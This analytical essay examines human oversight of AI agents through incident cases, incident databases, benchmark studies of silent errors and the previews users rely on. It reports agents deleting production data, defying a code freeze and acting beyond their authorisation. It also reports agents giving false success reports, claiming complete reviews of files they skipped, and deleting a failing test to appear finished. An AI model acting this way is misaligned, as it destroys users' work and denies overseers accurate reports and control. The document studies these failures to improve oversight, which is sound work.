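Some of the causes closely match those in the four cases. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction that was still in its input, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a long session, as it did for Yue. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because the model no longer has the instruction.

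A user who waited for the agent to report a problem would usually have heard nothing. Where a report recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and apologised in 21%. In the other 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. The prompt alone wasn't a much better warning. One agent meant to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads that character as the directory's name.

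The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that recorded the outcome. The user lost everything affected in 23%, for example personal files without a backup, and lost only part of it in 17%, such as work not yet saved to the project's history. The damage was easy to repair in 31% and took substantial effort to repair in 29%.

### What incident databases hold

Several organisations collect such incidents. METR keeps a database of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, and according to Mint it held 44 by May 2026. The AI Incident Database groups press articles under numbered incidents. Its Replit entry, *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025), includes an article from The Register. The OECD runs a monitor in which a program summarises news reports.

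Collections of incident reports show which failures are possible and help engineers look for a common cause. They are less reliable about how bad a case was, because the first reports appear before the outcome is known. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data, and the 30 hours in Crane's account were how long he had gone without an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again from the old backup. A PocketOS report in the AI Incident Database likewise describes Railway as offering no recovery path, and the title of the Replit entry mentions lost production data, although the rollback had worked.

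Press articles have the same weakness. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeats that Lemkin could not roll back, but also reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. Business Today lists Robb's keyboard at $15, while Mint says Muse accepted $600 for it.

None of these collections gives a rate of harm, because nobody reports the runs that went well, and many harmful runs go unreported too. A database would receive the same number of reports whether one run in a million ended in harm and every victim posted about it, or one run in 100,000 ended in harm and one victim in ten posted.

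The same gap limits the 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, or 28%, and Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. On those two numbers alone, sessions without prompts lead to about as many reports as their share of use predicts. The comparison is rough because the reports cover other products and earlier years, and some reporters probably didn't mention their settings. Automatic approval may well raise the risk, but the reports are not enough to show by how much.

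### Permissions, backups or speed

Some people blame these losses on ordinary carelessness rather than speed. They argue that the agents had access they should never have had, that the victims lacked proper backups, and that speed only made these mistakes look dramatic. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to live systems. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like handing over your keys with a to-do list, and that the risk depends on which keys you hand over.

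Crane's account supports much of this. He blames Railway for storing backups beside the data they protect and for tokens that could do anything. He rejects the word "decision" because he didn't know what the token allowed. Crane writes that no token could be restricted. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the page for creating tokens made the broadest the easiest to pick. In both accounts, a token for managing web addresses could delete a company's data.

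The nine seconds reflect the speed of Railway's system more than the speed of the agent. A tired technician who typed the same command would have destroyed the volume just as quickly.

If the token had been limited to web addresses, the command would have failed at any speed. If the dashboard's 48-hour delay had applied, the agent would have sent the command just as fast with the same token, but Crane could have undone it ten minutes later. Either change would have prevented the loss, so the case doesn't show that permissions mattered and speed didn't. A separate backup under Crane's control would not have prevented the deletion, but it could have spared his customers most of the weekend's disruption.

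Narrower permissions would have prevented the other three losses. Yue wanted only suggestions, so OpenClaw needed to read her mail but not delete it. Replit's agent did not need access to the live database during a freeze, and Muse could have negotiated without Robb's address. Speed was clearly also a factor only in Yue's case. If the agent had deleted one email a minute, she would have lost only a handful while she was sending messages and running to the machine.

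The rival reading is therefore mostly right about what to fix first, but it is weaker as a general solution because agents often need the dangerous permission to do their work. OpenClaw would have needed to be able to delete once Yue had approved a list of suggestions. In the 290-report study, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks reached beyond the project the agent was working on, and a tighter boundary might have prevented those. The other 58% stayed inside the project, where a coding agent has to be able to change files.

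Users also tend to loosen tight limits. One Cursor user in the study switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A user who has loosened a limit still depends on having a backup or enough time to object.

### Which cases a longer window would have changed

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case for a longer veto window. Crane noticed and reacted in less than ten minutes, and he knew at once that the deletion was wrong. A one-hour delay would probably have given him enough time to stop it, and Railway already delayed the same action by 48 hours on another route.

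A delay would have helped Yue too, but it would have had to last longer than her run to the machine, since messages from her phone had no effect. Holding each deletion for a few minutes would have saved most of the mail. A stop button that ended the program would have been simpler, and it would not have slowed the agent on days when it worked properly.

Lemkin had already refused the command in advance by ordering a freeze, but the agent's software let it through anyway. A delay before the command ran would have given him a chance to refuse again. That could have helped if he had been watching and the software had enforced his second refusal, but blocking the command would have been more reliable.

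Robb had hours between the deal and the visit but no veto window, because a window opens only when somebody tells the user about the action, and Muse reported the sale after it had failed. A longer delay without a message would have changed nothing. A single question before Muse sent the address would have been enough, even with no time limit on the agent's side. At Hugging Face, the window would have had to last more than a week for OpenAI to notice, and no test could run under such a delay.

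The larger collection suggests that cases like Crane's may be common. In the 290-report study, among cases where it was clear when or whether the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% were still unaware, mostly people whose passwords an attacker could have stolen without their knowledge. If most users notice at once and 40% of the losses are still permanent, a short delay before deletions become final would probably have prevented many of those losses. The 83% figure is almost certainly too high for all accidents, because people don't report losses they haven't noticed.

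## Tests of agents whose errors raise no alarm

Management by exception needs a detector to alert the supervisor to wrong actions. Airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55% of the events that their automation failed to announce, and the user of an agent usually has fewer instruments to check. If a wrong action produces a signal with probability $d$, a user who relies on these signals can stop at most a share $d$ of the wrong actions, however long the veto window is and however good her judgement.

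A detector compares the state of something with the state it should be in. A reactor alarm can do this because a sensor measures the temperature and engineers have set a limit. Often there is no such limit for an agent's work. An operating system can check that a command is valid and that the user may run it, and a test can check the results its writer thought of. But if an agent is deleting customer records, no program has a list of the customers the user wanted to keep. The remaining signals, such as a question or a report of a problem, come from the agent, so they depend on the same model that made the mistake.

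### How an error stays quiet

The simplest silent error is a wrong command that runs without an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, calls an action a silent failure if it appears to succeed and so alerts neither the agent nor any later check. For example, a model may invent an option for a command. If the computer rejects the option, the agent gets an error message and can try again. If the computer accepts it but does something slightly different, the mistake affects every later step that relies on the result. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a cleanup job in which Claude Code used valid commands to delete every file it found, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

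Tests catch some of these errors, but only when they check what was damaged. A test that loads the customer page will pass even if the right customers are no longer in the database. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single parts. An agent can also delete a test. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of cases in which agents misread their situation, includes a coding agent that took some non-zero results as proof that it had fixed a fault, then deleted the test script and finished, although the errors were still there.

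Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction that is no longer in its context. OpenClaw dropped Summer Yue's order to wait when it condensed a long conversation. According to SmarterArticles, she later asked the agent whether it remembered the order, and it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question repeated the order, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the model's context while it was deleting her mail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents make more errors as the context gets longer, because they drift from their role and act on out-of-date constraints.

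Other errors appear only when an agent's actions are considered together. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment can make fifty payments of $90 without breaking the limit. Similarly, in the invoice scenario that Hossain and colleagues tested, only the combined steps broke the user's instruction. A permission check can also examine only part of what runs. *SABER* (2026), an unrelated benchmark for coding agents with the same name, bases some of its tasks on a public vulnerability report in which the list of allowed commands did not match what the program then executed.

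Errors can also disappear when an agent delegates work, because it usually receives a subagent's summary and condenses it further for the user. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that such a summary can hide the step that mattered, and that the system that acted may also explain and validate its own work. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, and found clear evidence of a record of the agents' actions in 37, but of a validator independent of the agent in only 4. Some systems may have validators that their developers haven't described publicly.

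### A wrong assumption at step 12

In an invented example of how these errors combine, a user asks an agent to remove inactive customers from a database and tidy up the programs that use it, and the agent takes 200 steps. At step 12 it reads a column called "last order" and assumes that a blank means the customer has never ordered. But the column records only website orders, and 600 of the company's customers order by phone.

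| Step | What the agent does | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reads the column and misinterprets the blanks | A successful read |
| 30 | Lists 4,000 customers as inactive | A plausible number |
| 75 | Deletes them | "4,000 rows deleted" |
| 110 | Deletes invoices that no longer belong to anyone | A success message |
| 160 | Runs the tests | Every test passes |
| 200 | Reports to the user | "Removed 4,000 inactive customers, all tests pass" |

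If the assumption is correct, so is every step after the twelfth. The agent detects no problem, so it doesn't ask the user about the assumption. Spot checks at steps 50, 100 and 150 would find competent work. If the program asks for approval at step 75, the prompt describes the deletion as removing 4,000 customers who have never ordered, which is what the user wanted. She can catch the mistake only if she knows what the column leaves out or happens to recognise a name on the list.

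Long tasks make a silent error likely even when the agent is reliable at each step. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a silent error, about 63% of 200-step tasks will contain at least one. At 0.1% per step, the share is about 18%.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured errors that an ordinary check of the results would miss. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the agent may consult a programming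 forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account.

The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, and the agent could always finish the job without them. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent programs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. The program made some difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's own program and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

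None of the obvious warning signs separated the bad runs from the good ones. Agents finished the task in 6,327 runs and overstepped in 19.1% of those, so a finished job told the user nothing. Reasoning effort made no difference overall, at 19.3% for low effort and 19.1% for high. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect:

| Pairs of tasks | Overstepping in one version | Overstepping in the other |
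|---|---|---|
| 91 pairs | 17.9% when the forbidden action did direct harm | 20.8% when it did not |
| 87 pairs | 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions | 23.5% under ordinary pressures |

The difference in the 91 pairs could be due to chance, but the one in the 87 pairs is unlikely to be. A monitor that looks for attackers would therefore miss many of these errors. A monitor that looks for harm would also miss many, since 36.6% of the overstepping came in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm. Some of that overstepping would hardly matter to a user, such as when an agent adds a reaction to her own pull request.

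The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, which raises the figure, but the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, which lowers it. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a person's independent labels in 97 of 100 runs. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the study doesn't show what happens over 200 steps.

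### Steps that change something

A program can't easily recognise a wrong action, but it can often recognise an action that changes something. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, asked whether detecting changes would be a useful substitute for detecting errors. They studied agents that handle airline and shop customers in a simulation, and separated actions that change records, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. Between 14% and 18% of the steps changed records.

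They then compared each run with a correct reference run and counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind it contained. They estimated how these differences affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Model and domain | Fall in odds per extra or missing change | Fall in odds per extra or missing lookup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
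| GPT-5, shop | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 92% | 9% |

A 96% fall in the odds of success would cut an agent's chance of success from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 11%.

Part of this result comes from the design of the test. The simulation scores a run by the final state of the records, so an extra lookup can't directly cause a failure. The comparison also counts actions without checking what they do, so cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one would not change the count. And a change often goes wrong because of an earlier lookup, as at step 12. The figures are good evidence for putting a check before changes, but they are weak evidence about where mistakes begin.

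Cuadron and colleagues tested a check in which a second model describes each change in plain words and asks the user to confirm it before the agent makes it. With Qwen3-Thinking on a corrected set of airline tasks, this raised the success rate from 58.0% to 68.7%. Reminding the agent of its rules before each change gave 68.0%, and the two together gave 78.7%. In the shop tasks, the confirmations raised success from 66.9% to 80.5%, but adding the reminders lowered it slightly to 77.7%.

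The "users" who confirmed were also language models, which had instructions about what they wanted and did not get bored. People are less dependable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the planted commands. At one change in every six or seven steps, a 200-step task would require about 30 confirmations. The check also does not cover harm from reading. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. The model also searched her home directory and opened a private finance file there, without changing anything.

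### Reports of work the agent did not do

A user who lets an agent run unwatched usually relies on its final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are true. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security faults or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review. The files contained planted defects, and each set fit within every model's input limit. The researchers used the record of tool calls to see which files the agent had read. Their standard was lenient, since they counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

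| What the agent did and reported | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left files out in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews, and in 80.4% of those the report was misleading. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users had a reason to look again. The undisclosed gaps are more worrying for management by exception. Agents disclosed no gap in 988 reviews, and a user who assumed those reviews were complete would have been wrong in 622 of them, or 63%.

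These jobs were deliberately hard, and Smyth and colleagues write that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 63% figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, which are also the jobs people are most likely to delegate without checking. The researchers also write that they had only five scenarios, which they developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

In a second experiment, with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to use subagents and forbade the other half from using them. Subagents raised the share of reviews that covered every file. When a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. One likely reason is that the main agent gets no information about what a subagent skipped. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which says the model can pass on subagents'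 claims without verifying them.

The problem appears milder in customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families served customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed in 1,730. In 616 of these, the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. If every successful agent also reported success, about 7% of all reports of success were false. The figure was about 12% for the airline and the shop, and 0.4% for the telecoms company.

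Advani suggests that the telecoms agents made fewer false claims because the simulated customer could check the result independently. This is a hypothesis, since there was only one setting of this kind, but it is plausible. A customer who can see that her phone still doesn't work will tell the agent, whereas the airline's database raised no such alarm.

Other language models had difficulty finding the false reports afterwards. Advani asked five models to judge the conversations and measured how often each rated a false report as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best score was 0.64, and giving the judges the full specification of the task did not help. They tended to accept confident closing words as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of labelled examples scored about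 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false reports and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on the airline conversations and tested it on the shop ones, or the reverse. A company could use such a classifier to detect some silent failures, but people would first need to find and label enough of them in its own work.

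### Agents that stop to ask

A common reply is that agents can raise their own exceptions. When an agent stops to ask, it alerts the user and the work waits, so the user's reaction time no longer matters. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code does this in ordinary use, and more often on complex tasks. It is not yet known whether it also does so when something is about to go wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' study has the best evidence so far. Their agents could ask a simulated user questions, and the user refused forbidden actions but never volunteered where the limits were. Agents asked at least one question before finishing in 31.8% of runs, from 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked a question and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. After adjustment for the model, program, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds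 of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked.

The agents chose when to ask, so this result is a correlation. A model that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The simulated user also answered every question correctly and immediately, while a real user may be away or may approve without reading.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how useful the agents' questions were as a warning. Agents asked something and still overstepped in 31.8% × 14.0%, or about 4.5%, of all runs. They overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, which leaves about 14.7% in which they did so without asking. So in roughly 77% of the bad runs, a supervisor who waited for questions would have heard nothing before the job was done. The study doesn't report whether the questions in the other 23% concerned the forbidden action, so it can't show that agents stop at the right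 moments.

Asking a person also requires the agent to doubt itself and act on the doubt. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that tool-using agents rarely stop because of their own judgements of the evidence they have found. The study tested small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which are far weaker than commercial agents. Stopping in the study meant ending a search rather than consulting a person.

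There is little direct evidence on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy over a long task. Advani's results suggest that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy, since the false reports sounded like the true ones. Longer reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest share of false claims among its failures, at 79%. It often reasoned that the action must have worked, without checking.

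### How long a silent error lasts

None of these tests measures how long an error would have gone unnoticed. Each run ends within minutes, and the researchers then compare the result with an answer they already have. Users have no such answer, so an error usually goes unnoticed until somebody needs whatever is wrong or missing. In the Hugging Face case, that took OpenAI nine days.

Simple arithmetic shows which errors last longest. Suppose an agent has wrongly deleted $k$ customers, and each of them contacts the company at random about once every $D$ days. The first contact will come after an average of

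$$\frac{D}{k} \text{ days}$$

If each of the 600 phone customers in the example calls once every 300 days on average, the first call comes within about half a day. If the agent had wrongly deleted only 6 customers, the average wait would be 50 days. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the chance that nobody has called by the time the last good copy expires is $e^{-30/50}$, or about 55%. Even if a customer does call in time, the clerk may assume she is new and enter her again, leaving the error unnoticed.

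## Previews of an agent's actions and how well they work

A supervisor has nothing to react to when an error is silent, but she can still catch it if she sees what an action will change before the agent carries it out. A preview describes the action's effect or shows it in a trial run, and the agent doesn't act until she has looked.

The idea resembles the predictive display, which drew a remote arm's position over a late television picture so that its operator could steer without waiting. Each part of that display has a counterpart in the four kinds of preview that agents can use:

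| | What serves as the model | What the user sees in advance | Who commits, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive display | A computer model of the arm | A drawing of the arm | The operator, by moving the control |
| Written plan | The agent's account of what it intends | A list of steps | The user, by approving the plan |
| Dry run | The real tool, with changes switched off | A list of changes | The user, by running the command for real |
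| Rehearsal in a copy | A copy of the system | The copy after the changes | The user, by merging the result |
| Predicted outcome | A language model | A description of the result | The user or a program, by allowing the action |

The purpose is different, though. The arm's operator needed the drawing because feedback from the arm reached her late. An agent's user can see an action immediately and still be too late to stop it, so her preview has to hold the action back. This is closer to Sheridan's stricter version, in which commands reach the machine only after the operator is satisfied with a simulation. The operator also knew what she meant by the movement she was watching, because it was her own, while an agent's user has to work out what the agent intends and then judge whether she wants it.

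### One deletion, previewed four ways

In the database job described earlier, the agent reads a blank in the "last order" column as "never ordered". It is about to delete 4,000 customer records, including those of 600 customers who order by phone, and then any invoices left without a customer.

With a written plan, the agent lists its steps and starts only after the user approves them. Here the steps would be to find the customers who have never ordered, delete them, delete invoices without a customer and run the tests. The user learns that the job will also delete invoices, and she can remove that step. The plan doesn't show how many customers the agent will delete, and it states the agent's guess about blank last-order dates as fact. If the first step were "find customers whose last-order date is blank", a user who knew the column would spot the mistake.

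In a dry run, a tool lists the changes a command would make without making them. Terraform, which companies use to manage servers and networks, does this by comparing the written settings with what exists, then listing what it would create, change or destroy. For the database, the dry run is a query that selects the same customers without deleting them, which gives the user the true number and every name. But a dry run of the invoice step would list nothing, because the customers still exist and every invoice still has an owner. To preview a chain of steps, a tool has to work out how each step changes the conditions for the next. The tool in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) checks a whole sequence of actions without carrying them out, but its world consists of toy blocks and a few known rules.

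A preview can cover a whole chain of actions if the agent carries them out in a copy. Developers already work this way with code. The agent edits a separate branch of the project, and the developer merges the changes if she approves of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete customers who have never ordered. In a copy of the database, the user might find 4,000 customers and 1,800 invoices missing. The missing invoices would reveal a mistake, because customers who have never ordered shouldn't have any.

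A rehearsal doesn't show the effects of anything the copy leaves out. If the live system emails every customer whose account closes and the copy has its mail switched off, the user won't learn about the 4,000 emails from the rehearsal. Merging is also harder than with code. The live database keeps taking orders during the rehearsal, so the user can't replace it with the copy, and a program has to repeat the deletions on the live one. A copy also protects the original only if the agent can't reach the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database.

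To predict an outcome, a language model reads the proposed action and describes what would follow. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Its model predicts short-term and long-term effects, but not every change on the screen, and compares them with written rules. For the deletion, such a model might warn that the company would lose invoices it needs for its accounts, which a list of rows wouldn't show. But it can't determine the number of customers without querying the database. If it misreads the blanks the same way the agent did, it will confirm the mistake.

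### What has to hold

A user can safely base a decision on a preview only if the preview's model is accurate, the world has not changed since the preview was made, and the action that runs is the one the user saw.

Dry runs are the most accurate previews because they use the real tool and the real data. But Terraform can't determine some values in advance, such as the address of a server that doesn't exist yet. It marks them as unknown until it makes the change, which is safer than showing a plausible guess.

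The world can change because time passes between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this weakness in agents that read something in one step and act on it in a later one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in agents that use a web browser, since the page stays live during the seconds, or longer, that the agent takes to choose its next click. Asking a person stretches those seconds to minutes or hours. Suppose that one of the 4,000 customers places a new order every six hours on average. The chance that the list is still right after $t$ hours is

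$$e^{-t/6}$$

or 85% after one hour and 26% after eight. A supervisor who takes her time therefore makes her own preview less reliable, unless a program checks again just before the action. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes such a check for browser agents.

If the program checks again by repeating the selection, it may delete customers the user never saw, but if it uses the stored list, it may delete customers who have ordered since. It can avoid both problems by deleting only customers who are on the approved list and still match the rule. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out exactly that plan. It won't run the plan if its own record of the system has changed since, but it can miss changes made outside Terraform.

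Many databases allow a stricter preview. The program makes the deletion provisionally, shows the result, and then commits or undoes it. This meets all three conditions, because the preview is the action itself. But other programs can't change the affected records while the user reads, so a long review can stall a live system.

### Actions that nobody can rehearse

The provisional deletion works because one company controls the whole database. An agent that sends a payment or an email acts on systems that belong to others, which its user can't copy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about training language models to imitate software, gives irreversible operations, proprietary systems and the lack of a public version as reasons why running the real software can be infeasible. A service provider would also have to build and maintain a preview for each command, and scripts that people have already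 tested rarely need one.

Some payment companies offer a test mode with fake cards. It shows whether a request has the right form, but not whether the agent is about to charge the right customer. *Gecko* (2026) has a language model invent the services' replies and keep them consistent across calls. The agent uses these replies to refine its plan before it calls the real tools. This can catch a wrong argument or a missing step, but the invented service contains only facts that the model was given or made up.

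A draft is often the best preview of a message. It shows the exact words and the recipient, so only the recipient's reaction remains unknown. Matt Robb could have stopped Muse's message if he had seen a draft with his address in it.

### Approving a plan

People can read a plan carefully and still misjudge what will happen. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant that first wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Before the agent acted, each person said whether the plan could be trusted to give the correct outcome. The results below are for the 63 people who could change nothing:

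| Task | Experts' score for the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, while the results ranged from almost always right to never right. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, which few people noticed, and the agent carried out only one of them. The Japan plan had no fault, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried out the plan, so checking the plan more carefully could not have caught the mistake. Letting people correct each action raised the share of correct trips to about 23%.

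Letting people edit plans did not help them judge which plans to trust, and it increased the mental demand of the task. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 or 2.4, but made all three perfect plans worse on average.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the 6% for Japan is weak evidence about today's agents. The participants also had to learn an unfamiliar editing tool and earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result. The finding that people trusted bad plans almost as readily as good ones depends less on the model, and a current agent could make the problem worse by writing more polished plans.

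Professional developers also rely on plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. At least five treated the agent's plan as a reliable substitute for its work when they reviewed the result. One said, "I just look at the plan." Another said that watching and criticising every step would not scale if he had to move fast. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, so they could miss a departure from the plan until the end.

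One developer had learned that an agent can make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in that study had agents look for gaps in a plan before starting, sometimes by comparing several agents' answers, and kept the plan visible to the agent throughout the work.

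The shortcut is more reasonable for small tasks. The developers in the interviews broke their work into pieces that touched few files, which leaves an agent less room to drift, and Dhanorkar and colleagues say that longer tasks need separate study. Users do object to plans, and those using Claude Code reject 39% of them. But a user can reject a plan because she dislikes its approach without knowing whether the agent will follow the one she accepts.

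### How well models predict what will happen

Language models are good at predicting the next state in small worlds with fixed rules. In *From Word to World* (2025), models trained on records of two text games predicted the next state correctly 98% to 99% of the time. In a simulated web shop, accuracy levelled off at around 55% for models that had seen only a few examples.

Models predict the effects of an agent's actions in real software imperfectly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested them on 2,170 moments from real runs. Each model received the history and the agent's next action and predicted the result, and another model compared the prediction with what really happened. The research team's own model had the highest average score, 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores average five ratings, for qualities such as format and realism, so they are not the percentage of predictions that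 were correct. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five. Newer models may do better.

Even a high score would not make a model a safe source of previews. The benchmark requires an exact match for results that follow from the history, such as the output of a calculation. For files that existed before the run, it accepts any plausible content, which is fair because a simulator can't know what is on a particular computer. But a user about to run a command that deletes customers most needs to know how many it will delete, and that number depends on data that existed before the run.

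The same team found that its model learned during training to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The team changed the training to counter this. A predictor biased towards predicting success would be especially harmful in a preview.

Predictions over many steps are less accurate. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks in web browsers and desktop programs. The models correctly chose which of two screens would come next 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote out a whole procedure, it matched the correct one for only 50% to 65% of tasks. This rose to between 85% and 95% when they were given the relevant tutorial, so a large part of what they lacked was knowledge of the particular software. The figures for whole procedures are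 all multiples of five, which suggests a small sample. Errors also compound over steps. A model that predicts each step correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten steps in a row right about 20% of the time.

Previews also tend to be wrong where accuracy matters most. The predictor in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) kept learning as the agent changed, and it predicted 84% to 86% of results in a text-based science game exactly. It still missed about a quarter of the steps that ended the game, which are the game's closest equivalent to irreversible actions. A predictor that stopped learning fell from 81% to 68%, probably because the agent began to reach unfamiliar situations. According to *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine-learning programs, a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs,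 where accurate predictions would be most useful to an agent searching for a good program.

An agent can make this worse by using the predictor to choose its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a search for the best predicted outcome can favour actions whose results the predictor overrates. If the predictor misses the invoices that one of ten cleanup scripts would lose, that script looks the cleanest, so the agent picks it and shows the user the same mistaken prediction.

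### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues avoid guesswork by working out an action's consequence from a record of what the agent has already done. In their invoice example, the screen shows a quote of the user's restriction, the tool, file and recipient, and the fact that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded events that this fact is based on. She decides whether the request is a violation, because the screen doesn't label it as one. If the details change after her review, the design calls for a new check.

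This screen had the fewest unsafe approvals in the experiment, but people found it more work than an ordinary prompt. They rated its workload at 43 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27 for the ordinary prompt.

In the study with people, the statements on the screen were always true. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether the program behind the screen could find the violations. Of 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other 6. It caught 69 of the 80 that depended on several steps together, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. An agent that works through outside services will often leave such gaps in the record. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when such a summary is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be studied next.

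### Less reading, or later reading

A preview saves time if it is much shorter than the work it describes. Suppose an agent's job includes 30 changes. The median time on the consequence screen was 33 seconds, so approving the changes one by one would take about 16 minutes. Reading a one-page plan might take three. But the user saves those 13 minutes by trusting the agent to follow the plan, and the Japan trip experiment shows how that can fail.

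Dry runs and rehearsals are more faithful, and they give the user as long as she likes to object, provided the job can wait. They can also be very long. At two seconds a name, the list of 4,000 customers takes more than two hours to read. A random sample helps with common mistakes. If the screen shows 20 of the customers with their invoices, the chance that it includes at least one of the 600 phone customers is

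$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 96\%$$

With only 6 wrong customers on the list, the chance would be 3%.

The burden of reviewing an agent's proposed changes is largest for code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted coding agents. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reviewing that much code would take 25 to 50 hours a week. The agent can safely make all these changes on a branch first, but someone still has to read them before merging. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they also have to review the code again each time the agent fixes something, because the fix may have changed other parts.

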